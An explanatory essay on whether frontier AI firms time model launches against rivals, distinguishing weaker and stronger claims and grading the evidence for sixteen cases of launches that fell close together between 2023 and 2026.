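# Launches timed against rivals at frontier AI firms, and what they show about the pace of releases

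## What it means to time a launch against a rival

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI held a livestream to present GPT-4o, a new model for its chatbot, ChatGPT. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) noted in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* that Google's annual developer conference, Google I/O, was due to start the next day.

Counter-programming means choosing the date or hour of an announcement or release because of a rival's event. The word comes from television. Merriam-Webster still defines the noun *counterprogramming* only as scheduling programs to draw viewers away from what competitors are showing at the same time, and dates its first known use to about 1966. Dictionary.com dates the verb *counterprogram* to 1960–65. In a famous case in January 1992, the Fox network ran a live, football-themed episode of the sketch show *In Living Color* against the Super Bowl's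 halftime show, with a clock on screen counting down to the second half. About 22 million people watched. The tactic required Fox to know when halftime was and have an episode ready to air, but not to have a better product than the Super Bowl.

One weakness of the analogy to television is that a programmer can read about two AI models and try both on the same day, whereas a viewer who switched to Fox stopped watching the other channel. Timing alone therefore helps an AI firm mainly by drawing attention away from a rival.

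Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they appear. An announcement is a public statement that a model or feature exists, whether or not anyone can use it yet. A release is the moment it becomes available to outside users, fully or in a restricted form. "Launch" covers either, or both at once. The gap between announcement and release can be wide, and one announcement can cover two or more releases. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first.

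Five American firms matter most here. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by researchers who broke away from OpenAI (Goldman, 2024, *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up*). Google develops the Gemini models and presents them at I/O. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also builds models. *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up*, a newsletter piece published by The Business Index in early September 2026, reported that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released major models in the same week. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok and has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.

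### From training run to launch day

Pretraining a frontier model teaches a very large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and may use them before the final version exists. When OpenAI presented its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it had used early versions to improve the training of later ones.

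Developers rarely publish how long each stage lasts, but what they do disclose suggests months. OpenAI credited the recent progress of its coding tools to research projects "spanning months or years". When its GPT-5.2 model came out in December 2025, an executive said that the company had been building it for many months and does not turn such models around in a week, as Fortune (2025) reported. A company has reasons to look unhurried, but the size of the job makes her claim easy to believe. Work can also be interrupted for longer than a developer could make up between a rival's morning announcement and that afternoon. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments against break-ins and break-outs, and that its largest planned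 run was still on hold.

Developers test a model after training it, though they also test snapshots during training. The fullest public record of these tests is the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from help with biological weapons to skill at coding. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without the training to make it harmless, and used their findings in the launch decision. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, according to AiNews.

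Two dates in Anthropic's card show roughly how long the later part of this process took. The model's training data ends in June 2026, and the card is dated September 1, so the rest of training, the final tests and the writing of the card took three months at most. A new generation might need longer, since version 5.1 is presumably a smaller step. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final snapshots, so those tests could begin only after training ended. Because they come between a finished model and its launch, a firm in a hurry would be tempted to save time on them.

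Testing can also show that a firm has more to build before launch. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, needed classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had spent "the past few months" improving the safeguards before it judged them robust enough for general use. Governments may also want to test models before launch, and they set their own timetables. After that release, Anthropic said it was working more closely with the US government on pre-launch testing.

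A model is ready when it has finished training and passed the tests its developer requires before release. The other work around and after that point is closer to logistics. Selected customers get the model early; some ran their own tests on Fable 5, and Anthropic published their feedback in the announcement. The firm finishes the system card and either reserves enough chips to meet expected demand or admits users in stages. It also briefs the press. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its research vice presidents explained new safety rules at a briefing with reporters. Companies often hold such briefings under embargo, meaning that reporters get the facts early and promise not to publish them before a set time. On launch day, the firm publishes a web page and switches on access.

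The little testimony on how far ahead firms set launch dates is weak. Summarizer's *Competitive Timing and PR Strategy*, a machine-generated digest of an April 2026 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, includes a comment from an unnamed user who claims to work at OpenAI. The commenter says that a launch has usually been "in the works and scheduled for a while", and that the company lines up reporters and influencers well in advance for 10 a.m. Pacific time. Nobody can check who wrote this, and a loyal employee might write it even if it were false, but it is plausible.

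Advance coordination makes it hard to react to a rival's launch the same morning, but a firm can still choose, weeks ahead, to launch on the eve of a conference whose date is already public. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that if every firm has two big things to announce each month, it only has to hold one back for a couple of days, or rush one out a couple of days early, to time it against a rival's.

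The stages differ in how far a rival's plans could shift them at short notice. Pretraining and post-training take months, and building safeguards can too. A firm can start this work earlier or use more chips, but it cannot time it to finish on a particular day. Final tests and the system card probably take weeks, and a firm can shorten them, though this has drawbacks. It can move the launch date by a few days if the arrangements for reporters, customers and chips can move too. The hour is the easiest thing to change, at least until the embargo notices have gone out. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on February 5, 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) described the launches as a duel. Either firm could have chosen its launch time with the other in mind, but the models themselves would have taken months to build.

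### Knowing the date and having something to show

Like Fox in 1992, a firm that wants to counter-program needs to know when its rival will act and to have something fit to launch.

Conference dates are public in advance, so rivals can plan launches around them. BGR's *Will ChatGPT Steal Google's Thunder Again Ahead Of I/O 2025?* (2025) speculated about a repeat of the previous year, based only on the conference date and what had happened in 2024. In *How OpenAI Stole Google’s Thunder*, the technology writer Om Malik explained that the contest of May 2024 was uneven because OpenAI made a standalone product announcement, while Google was hosting an annual developer conference with much more to cover. He thought the comparison unfair but added that the market made it anyway. The timing is uneven too, because a company can schedule a livestream for almost any day but cannot easily move a conference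 once people have booked their flights.

Launches without a published date are harder to anticipate, and rivals depend on leaks to do so. After OpenAI's developer day in November 2023, The Information, a technology news outlet, noted that it had reported two of the main items, custom chatbots and a store for them, months before. But a leak of that sort reveals the product, and a firm needs the date to counter-program a launch. Testing can also reveal that a product is coming. In the weeks before GPT-4o appeared, a mysterious chatbot about as good as GPT-4 turned up on a public benchmarking website, and Altman made winking references to it online, as Metz and Ghaffary recalled. Customers with early access and reporters at briefings may know the date, and many of them deal with more than one AI firm. A habit such as always launching at 10 a.m. narrows down the time further.

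Outsiders can only guess how often word of a launch date reaches a rival, but firms certainly want such information. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the advisers on their stock market listings for insight into the other company's plans, according to the Reuters reporting in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), and some banks that worked for both companies put up barriers between their teams to stop leaks. The plans the executives asked about were for selling shares, not launching models.

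A firm can announce a product before it is ready to release it, which makes it easier to have something to show when a rival launches. OpenAI could announce Astra before it was ready to let everyone use it, and at the GPT-4o livestream it demonstrated a voice mode that paying users would get only in the following weeks. One Hacker News commenter suspected, half-jokingly and without evidence, that OpenAI keeps two or three unannounced releases ready at any time to draw attention away from competitors. A large firm hardly needs such a stockpile, because its teams finish models and features all year round and something is usually close to done.

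When OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT, it had some knowledge of a rival's plans and a product that was nearly ready. Reuters reported that in late 2022 OpenAI heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people with knowledge of the episode told the reporters that Altman immediately ordered staff to rush out a chatbot of their own, and ChatGPT was released two weeks later. Reuters doesn't mention OpenAI knowing a launch date for Anthropic's project. OpenAI's own work must have been well advanced, since two weeks is far too short to train a large language model from scratch.

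### Four claims of different strength

People who call a launch "timed" against a rival may mean any of the following.

- **(a)** The firm chose the hour or day with a rival in mind.
- **(b)** The firm moved the date, by days or weeks, because of a rival.
- **(c)** The firm cut work or testing to make the date.
- **(d)** Rivalry sets the firm's release cadence, that is, how often it releases models over months and years.

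Claim (a) is the easiest to make. Android Central's *Google showcases a potential answer to GPT-4o ahead of I/O* (2024) said on the day of the livestream that OpenAI's timing was no accident, on the grounds that Google's event was about a day away. That may well be right, but a date alone can't show whether the timing was deliberate or lucky. Showing that would take testimony from inside the firm or a long enough run of launches to compare with chance.

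For (b), we need to know the earlier plan. The ChatGPT story comes close, because people with knowledge of the matter described an order to speed up, but they did not give the date it replaced.

Claim (c) is a more serious accusation than (b), and it does not follow from (b). A firm can launch a week early without skipping anything if the finished model would otherwise have gone unused for that week. A firm can also cut corners without moving its date, for example by dropping some tests when it is running late for a launch day set long in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a clause under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews reported. A firm that invoked such a clause might lower its safety requirements because of a rival's release and still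 launch on the day it had planned.

Claim (d) concerns release racing, which means releasing sooner or more often than a firm otherwise would because of what rivals release or seem about to release. The Reuters story opens with a similarly broad claim that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Its evidence from 2022 is one product that OpenAI brought forward, which supports (b). This could be the first step in an argument for (d), but one hurried launch isn't enough to establish how many models the two firms would have released over the next four years if they had ignored each other.

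An invented case shows that (a) can be true while (d) is false. Suppose a firm named Alder finishes a new model every six months, because training and testing take that long on the chips it owns. One model is ready on March 2, and Alder's publicity staff would be happy to launch it on any day in the next two weeks. A rival, Birch, has a conference on March 12, so they pick March 11. Claim (a) is clearly true, since the staff would name Birch as their reason for choosing that date. Without Birch, Alder might have launched on March 5, six days earlier, with the same tests behind the model, and the next model would still arrive in September. The public gets ten models over five years either way, so (d) is false.

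Rivalry could also set the pace of releases without any firm timing its launches against a rival's. Alder might hear that Birch is pulling ahead, buy more chips, shorten its cycle to four months, and then launch each model on the first free Tuesday, regardless of its rivals' schedules. A list of launch dates that fell close together would not reveal this effect.

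## Launches that fell on or beside a rival's, 2023 to 2026

AI firms seldom explain their launch dates clearly. The table below lists the best-attested cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a firm launched close to a rival, and grades the evidence that the timing was deliberate. "Dates alone" means that the closeness of the dates is the only evidence. "Reported change" means that a news outlet has reported that a firm moved the day or hour of its launch, and "reported motive" means that the outlet also gave the rival as the reason. "Firm's word" means that the company has admitted or denied timing the launch against the rival.

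The table includes only new models and headline products, mostly those launched within two days of a rival's. AI firms publish so often that a looser rule would fill it with coincidences. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed 306 OpenAI updates by mid-November 2026, so nearly any rival's launch will fall close to one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 came out more than two days after a rival's model, but they are included because reporters linked each release to that model.

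| Date | What each firm launched | Gap | Announcement or release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 6–7, 2023 | Google: Bard. Microsoft: Bing with an OpenAI model | 1 day | Bard announced; Bing released to a limited group | Dates alone |
| Mar. 14, 2023 | OpenAI: GPT-4. Anthropic: first public Claude. Google: PaLM for developers | Same day | GPT-4 released; Claude released on request; PaLM announced | Dates alone |
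| Nov. 4–6, 2023 | xAI: Grok. OpenAI: first DevDay | 2 days | Grok announced, with a small test group | Dates alone |
| Feb. 15, 2024 | Google: Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI: Sora | Hours | Both announced, with a few testers | Dates alone |
| Apr. 9, 2024 | Google: Gemini 1.5 Pro preview at Cloud Next. OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo with Vision | Same day | Both released to developers | Dates alone |
| May 13–14, 2024 | OpenAI: GPT-4o. Google: I/O | 1 day | GPT-4o released, voice mode announced | Reported change and motive |
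| Dec. 5–20, 2024 | OpenAI: series of 12 launches. Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash on Dec. 11 | Same day | Mixed | Dates alone |
| Mar. 25, 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI: image generation in GPT-4o | Same day | Both released | Dates alone |
| Aug. 5, 2025 | OpenAI: gpt-oss. Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1. Google: Genie 3 | Same day | First two released; Genie 3 announced | Dates alone |
| Nov. 17–19, 2025 | xAI: Grok 4.1. Google: Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1 day each | All released | Dates alone |
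| Dec. 11, 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5.2, after Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days | Released | Reported change and motive; firm's word (partial denial) |
| Feb. 5, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | About 20 to 30 minutes | Both released, OpenAI's only in part | Reported change (of the hour) |
| Apr. 23, 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5, after an Anthropic model | 7 days | Both released | Dates alone |
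| July 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6. Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Same day | Both released | Dates alone |
| Sept. 1, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Same day | Fable 5.1 released; Astra announced | Dates alone |
| Sept. 28–29, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI: DevDay | 1 day | Sonnet 5.5 released | Dates alone |

Thirteen of the sixteen rows rest on dates alone. For some of them, the circumstances still make one explanation more likely than another.

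### Bard, Bing and the first Claude

On Monday, February 6, 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced a chatbot named Bard in a blog post. Only trusted testers could use it, but Pichai promised wider access within weeks. The same day, the public learned that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would hold an event at its headquarters on Tuesday. At that event, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on an OpenAI model and let a limited number of people try it. Google had already scheduled a presentation about search in Paris for Wednesday.

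In Google's promotional material, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on Wednesday, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The mistake is weak evidence that Google moved its date. Someone with another week might have checked the example, but chatbots of the time often made such errors, and companies have put them in advertisements they had plenty of time to check.

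Five weeks later, on March 14, OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users and opened a waiting list for developers. The same day, Anthropic introduced Claude, its first publicly available model, and took requests for access. Google also announced that it would open its PaLM language model to developers and put AI writing tools into Gmail and Google Docs. According to one anonymous account written three years later, Anthropic and Google both made their announcements shortly before 10 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI's usual launch time.

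OpenAI's rivals could have known roughly when GPT-4 would launch. On March 9, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's German subsidiary told an audience that it would arrive the following week, and the German technology site Heise reported it. That narrowed the date to five working days, which may have been enough for a firm with a finished product and a flexible schedule to time its own launch.

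It is unclear whether Anthropic gained anything by the choice. A small company that introduces its first model on the day of the year's most anticipated AI launch gets only a brief mention in coverage of its rival. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid looking like a latecomer, or may have already set its date and decided to keep it. Deliberately launching on a rival's date makes more sense for a firm that expects to win the comparison, or at least to appear in the headline.

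xAI's launch of Grok had a clearer target. It came on the weekend before OpenAI's first developer conference, DevDay, which OpenAI had announced for Monday, November 6, 2023. xAI offered Grok to a small group of testers in the United States and described it as a very early beta, the best it could do with two months of training. Launching at such an early stage suggests that xAI had some reason not to wait, though Musk has often rushed without a rival's conference to prompt him.

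### Sora and the crowded calendar of 2024

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on February 15, 2024. Its main novelty was how much text, audio or video it could take in at once, which for selected developers was up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). Hours later OpenAI showed Sora, which generates video from a written description. Plushcap, a site that lists companies' posts by date, lists the Sora post under the same day.

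Gemini 1.5 Pro read long documents and Sora made short films, so comparing their quality made little sense. They competed for attention, and Sora's clips were far easier to share. Altman spent part of the day inviting strangers to suggest scenes and posting the resulting videos. OpenAI could have shown the clips on almost any day that month, because it gave access only to safety testers and some artists and filmmakers, and did not release Sora to the public until December. The announcement could therefore have been a quick response to Google, but the timing could just as easily have been a coincidence, and nobody with knowledge of the decision has publicly settled the question.

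On April 9, Google opened its Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas and made Gemini 1.5 Pro available to developers in a public preview. That night Mistral, a French developer, posted a download link for its Mixtral 8x22B model. Plushcap lists the same date for OpenAI's general release of GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, a model that accepts images. OpenAI had offered that model as a preview since the previous November. Moving a product out of preview is about the easiest kind of launch, since it is already running and customers are already using it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o a month later, the day before Google I/O.

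On December 4, Altman announced that OpenAI would launch or demonstrate something on each of the next twelve weekdays, from December 5 to December 20. Google unveiled Willow, a quantum computing chip, on the day OpenAI released Sora. On December 11, Google introduced Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a feature that let developers build assistants that watch live video and talk about it. OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT's voice mode the next day. Google presented a video generator, Veo 2, on December 16, and a reasoning model on December 19. OpenAI finished the series on December 20 with a preview of o3, a stronger reasoning model.

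Some of these launches may have been responses to a rival's, but any weekday launch by Google in that period would have fallen on one of OpenAI's twelve days. Google had introduced the first Gemini on December 6, 2023, so a new generation about a year later also fits its own habits. Google's live video feature and OpenAI's came a day apart, which is too little time for either firm to have built anything in response, although OpenAI could have rearranged the order of its twelve days. The series itself is better evidence of intent than any single match within it, because a firm that launches something every weekday doesn't need to know when its rivals will move.

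### Same-day launches in 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, according to Plushcap's lists of their posts. On March 25, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model. For days afterward, people filled social media with pictures of themselves in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's launch overshadowed Google's, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the top of several rankings. Neither firm had published a date beforehand, so the overlap may not have been deliberate.

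According to Plushcap, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 and its o3 and o4-mini models on April 16. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on April 17. By then the two firms were launching so often that gaps of a day or two were fairly ordinary.

Before Google I/O on May 20 and 21, 2025, BGR wondered whether OpenAI would try to upstage the conference as it had the year before. OpenAI introduced Codex, a coding agent, on the Friday before the conference, but launched no new model on the eve. On the second day, it announced that it was buying a hardware startup founded by Jony Ive, the former Apple designer. Anthropic released Claude 4 on May 22, at its own developer event. These announcements are weak evidence of counter-programming, because a pattern broad enough to include a launch four days early, an acquisition and a rival's own event would find a match in most years.

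Three firms launched models on August 5, 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an upgrade aimed largely at programmers. Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which generates simulated worlds that a user can move around in, and gave access to a small group of researchers and artists.

These products barely competed with one another. The more interesting possible target was GPT-5, which reporters had been expecting in early August and which OpenAI released on August 7. Opus 4.1 was a modest improvement, and Anthropic promised substantially larger ones within weeks. Anthropic may have wanted to release Opus 4.1 before GPT-5 made it look worse. This is an inference from the timing and the size of the upgrade, and Anthropic may simply have finished the model that week.

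The launches bunched up again in November. xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on November 19. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5.2, on December 11. The dates for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are from *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's database of models. GPT-5.2 is the only one of these models whose maker reportedly changed the release date.

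### February 5, 2026

On Monday, February 2, three days before the best-known pair of launches, OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex, its coding agent (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). Sources' *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo* noted rumors that Anthropic would release a new Sonnet model as soon as that week, while Altman was hinting at a new OpenAI model that sounded imminent. Each firm therefore had good reason to think the other was close to a launch. The rumors were wrong about which Claude model was coming, since Anthropic was about to launch an Opus, its larger line.

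The two companies were also quarreling over Super Bowl advertisements. Both had bought them for that Sunday's game, and Altman had called Anthropic's "funny" but "clearly dishonest", as Fortune (2026) reported.

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The technology news site VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* that OpenAI had timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported that the two firms had set the same date and time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier.

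ForkLog gives no source for the schedule, and VentureBeat's article wrongly puts the launches on Wednesday. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* reprints the opening of VentureBeat's article, including the wrong weekday, so it doesn't independently confirm the schedule. Still, technology reporters would know a shared embargo hour firsthand, because both firms would have written it at the top of the briefing material.

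The actual gap has to be estimated because OpenAI's post has a date but no time. HellsMaddy (2026) linked to Anthropic's announcement on Hacker News, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, at 5:38:53 p.m. If that timestamp is in Coordinated Universal Time, as seems likely, it was 9:38:53 a.m. in California. A commenter in meetpateltech's thread about OpenAI's model also said that Anthropic had launched before 10 a.m.

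If both launches were scheduled for 10 a.m., OpenAI's usual hour, Anthropic's page was public at least 21 minutes early, which doesn't quite fit ForkLog's figure of 15 minutes for how far Anthropic moved its launch. Perhaps the page went live a little before the official time, or ForkLog's figure was the planned change rather than the actual one. If OpenAI launched at 10:00, the gap was a little over 20 minutes, and it would reach half an hour if OpenAI ran slightly late. The reports of a gap of "minutes" and of about half an hour are compatible if both are treated as approximate.

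GPT-5.3-Codex quickly surpassed one of Anthropic's best results for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line. The best OpenAI model until then, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored about 64%, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%. Constellation Research observed that Anthropic was comparing its model with GPT-5.2 just as OpenAI launched the successor. OpenAI's post compared GPT-5.3-Codex only with earlier OpenAI models. It included the new model's 64.7% on a test of general computer use, but not Opus 4.6's 72.7%. That afternoon, Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead in coding.

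The commenter in the Codex thread guessed that Anthropic had rushed to avoid including a comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. This seems unlikely, because Anthropic could hardly have tested a rival's unreleased model, and nobody would have expected its numbers in a post published at the same moment. A simpler motive is that the first of two launches briefly gets undivided attention. ForkLog reports the change without explaining it, so Anthropic may also have had a routine technical reason.

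If 10 a.m. Pacific is the customary launch time, as the self-described OpenAI employee on Hacker News claimed, two firms that pick the same day will often pick the same hour too. That hour falls in the working day on both American coasts and leaves engineers the afternoon to fix whatever breaks.

The shared day is harder to explain, but both firms had reason to release their news before the Super Bowl on Sunday. OpenAI had used Monday for its app, and companies tend to avoid Fridays. If each firm had chosen independently among the remaining three days, they would have matched one time in three. One of them may instead have learned the other's date from a reporter or an early customer. VentureBeat's word "timed" implies that OpenAI aimed at Anthropic's launch, but the matching times don't show which firm chose first. The only reported schedule change was to the hour of Anthropic's launch.

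In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the newsletter writer thezvi counted 212 pages in the system card Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 and 33 in the one OpenAI published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Even the shorter card would be hard to produce in response to a Monday rumor.

OpenAI's release was partial, however. Paying ChatGPT users got the model inside Codex, but developers who wanted to build on it directly had to wait for safe access, which OpenAI said would come "soon". The company was treating the model as its first with High cybersecurity capability, a category in its Preparedness Framework, and that is reason enough to stage the release. Staging would also be a convenient way to launch on a chosen date before everything was ready. On February 9, Altman announced that the model was reaching several outside programming tools, so part of the wait lasted only four days.

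Two details suggest that the safety work may have been hurried. Thezvi quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who noted that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the system that was testing it, "given the time pressure". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Thezvi considered the wording unambiguous. He also said he wouldn't have delayed the release by even a day just to avoid the fine.

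Both complaints bear on claim (c), that a firm cut work or testing to make a date, but neither establishes it. Time pressure at Anthropic could have come from OpenAI, from customers, or from a launch date that Anthropic had chosen months earlier. The SB 53 dispute is about what OpenAI's rule required, and nobody in it has identified a safeguard that OpenAI planned to build and then dropped to launch on February 5.

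### The rest of 2026

Releases did not slow down afterward. OpenAI released a much faster variant of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini mode for hard problems, before thezvi had finished reviewing the original GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that Anthropic had launched its latest model just one week before. That gap fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI timed its release to draw attention away from Anthropic's, which had already received its press coverage. OpenAI could have moved up the release of a finished model by some days, but so far the dates are the only evidence that it did.

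In July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 together on launch day, and xAI released a model the same week. A few days earlier, OpenAI had released a voice model, GPT-Live, which Platformer called a prelude to the larger set of announcements. It is harder to move one launch at short notice when it is part of a planned sequence, so a last-minute response to Meta is less likely, though OpenAI could have planned the whole week around a rumored date for Meta's launch.

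Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, the same day OpenAI said it would soon broadly release Astra, the first of its GPT-6 models. OpenAI could have written that announcement within hours as a reply to Anthropic. But it also had to explain restrictions on Astra's cybersecurity abilities before the release, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Meta and Google also released models that week, according to The Business Index, so the first days of September were crowded whatever OpenAI intended.

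Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Monday, September 28, 2026, the day before OpenAI's DevDay, much as OpenAI had released GPT-4o the day before Google I/O. But Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the last Monday of September the year before, September 29, 2025, when DevDay was on October 6. The two events were closer together in 2026 because OpenAI held its conference a week earlier. Anthropic may still have welcomed the coincidence, or kept its date because of it.

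Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 all came out in November. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was quoting the official prompting guide for Fable 5.2 by the 10th (Willison, 2026). Three leading firms updating their best models within a month is a sign of a fast pace of releases, but the table omits these launches because falling in the same month is not close enough to count as timed.

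### Public events and unannounced launches

OpenAI appears in every row of the table, counting the model behind Bing. It launches often. Reporters also compare every other firm with it, so a pair of launches without OpenAI attracts less notice and is less likely to appear in a list like this one.

In six of the sixteen cases, the rival had already announced a date. Microsoft launched a day before Google's Paris presentation, xAI two days before OpenAI's first DevDay, OpenAI a day before Google's I/O in 2024, and Anthropic a day before OpenAI's DevDay in 2026. OpenAI also launched on the opening day of Google's Cloud Next, and Google launched in the middle of OpenAI's December series. These launches came from five companies and may not have been timed deliberately.

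The preference for launching first is sensible. A firm that waits until after a rival's conference can respond to what was presented there, but if it launches the day before, reporters arrive with a comparison already in mind, and the host, who has rehearsed for weeks, can do little about it.

The remaining ten cases had no official date to aim at, although a Microsoft executive's remark had narrowed down GPT-4's. OpenAI often launched second in these cases. GPT-5.3-Codex came less than an hour after Opus 4.6, Sora came hours after Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 came a week after Anthropic's model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed Gemini 3 Pro by a day, and GPT-5.2 followed it by 23 days. These launches make it look as if OpenAI always has something nearly finished and waits for a rival to announce, but the order can be misleading. In February 2026, OpenAI was second only because Anthropic launched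 before the slot the two firms had shared.

Anthropic tends to launch just before OpenAI. It did so two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, about 20 minutes before GPT-5.3-Codex, and a day before DevDay in September 2026. The GPT-5.3-Codex case is the only one of the three in which Anthropic was reported to have changed its plans.

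## Three readings of the record

Another pair of launches came on September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper offshoots of Astra, within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, called this a sign of the labs' heated rivalry. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times three days earlier, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), gives some evidence of a motive. It cited three people who said Anthropic was considering launching a model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from Astra.

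But OpenAI released Astra only on September 3. Anthropic could hardly have built Opus 5.5 from scratch in 19 days, so it was probably deciding what to do with a model it already had. One of the Reuters sources said the model's safety was part of that decision. Both firms were also selling to the same businesses, which wanted lower prices and could switch to cheap models that anyone can download and run, so each had a reason to release a cheaper model that month whatever the other did.

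These facts can be read in three ways. On the rivalry reading, a firm releases models sooner, or more often, because of what a competitor has done or may do. On the publicity reading, the firm has already finished the model, and the rival's event affects only which day it launches. On the readiness reading, a firm launches when training, testing, computing capacity and governments allow, and launches coincide because the firms work at a similar pace for the same customers.

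### Rivals set the calendar

In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost much less. Its app reached the top of Apple's App Store, and some technology stocks fell sharply. On the night of January 27, OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive in a post on X and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

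To pull up a release is to bring it forward, so OpenAI's CEO was saying in public that a rival's model would change his company's dates. Such statements are rarely more direct. But TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'* quotes him as saying in his next sentence that "mostly" OpenAI was excited to keep working through its research roadmap.

OpenAI's next release gives the rivalry reading little support. The company released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31, 11 days after R1 came out. Altman had already written on January 17 that o3-mini was finished and that he planned to ship it in about a couple of weeks. OpenAI may have brought other releases forward, but Altman didn't name any in the post.

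The account of ChatGPT's origin is better evidence, because it describes an order rather than a promise. ARY News' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) carries the Reuters story about Altman fast-tracking a chatbot in 2022. It also argues that the tension between Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, influences how quickly AI tools come out. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa." But both firms release something every few weeks, so their releases would probably fall close together even if the firms ignored each other.

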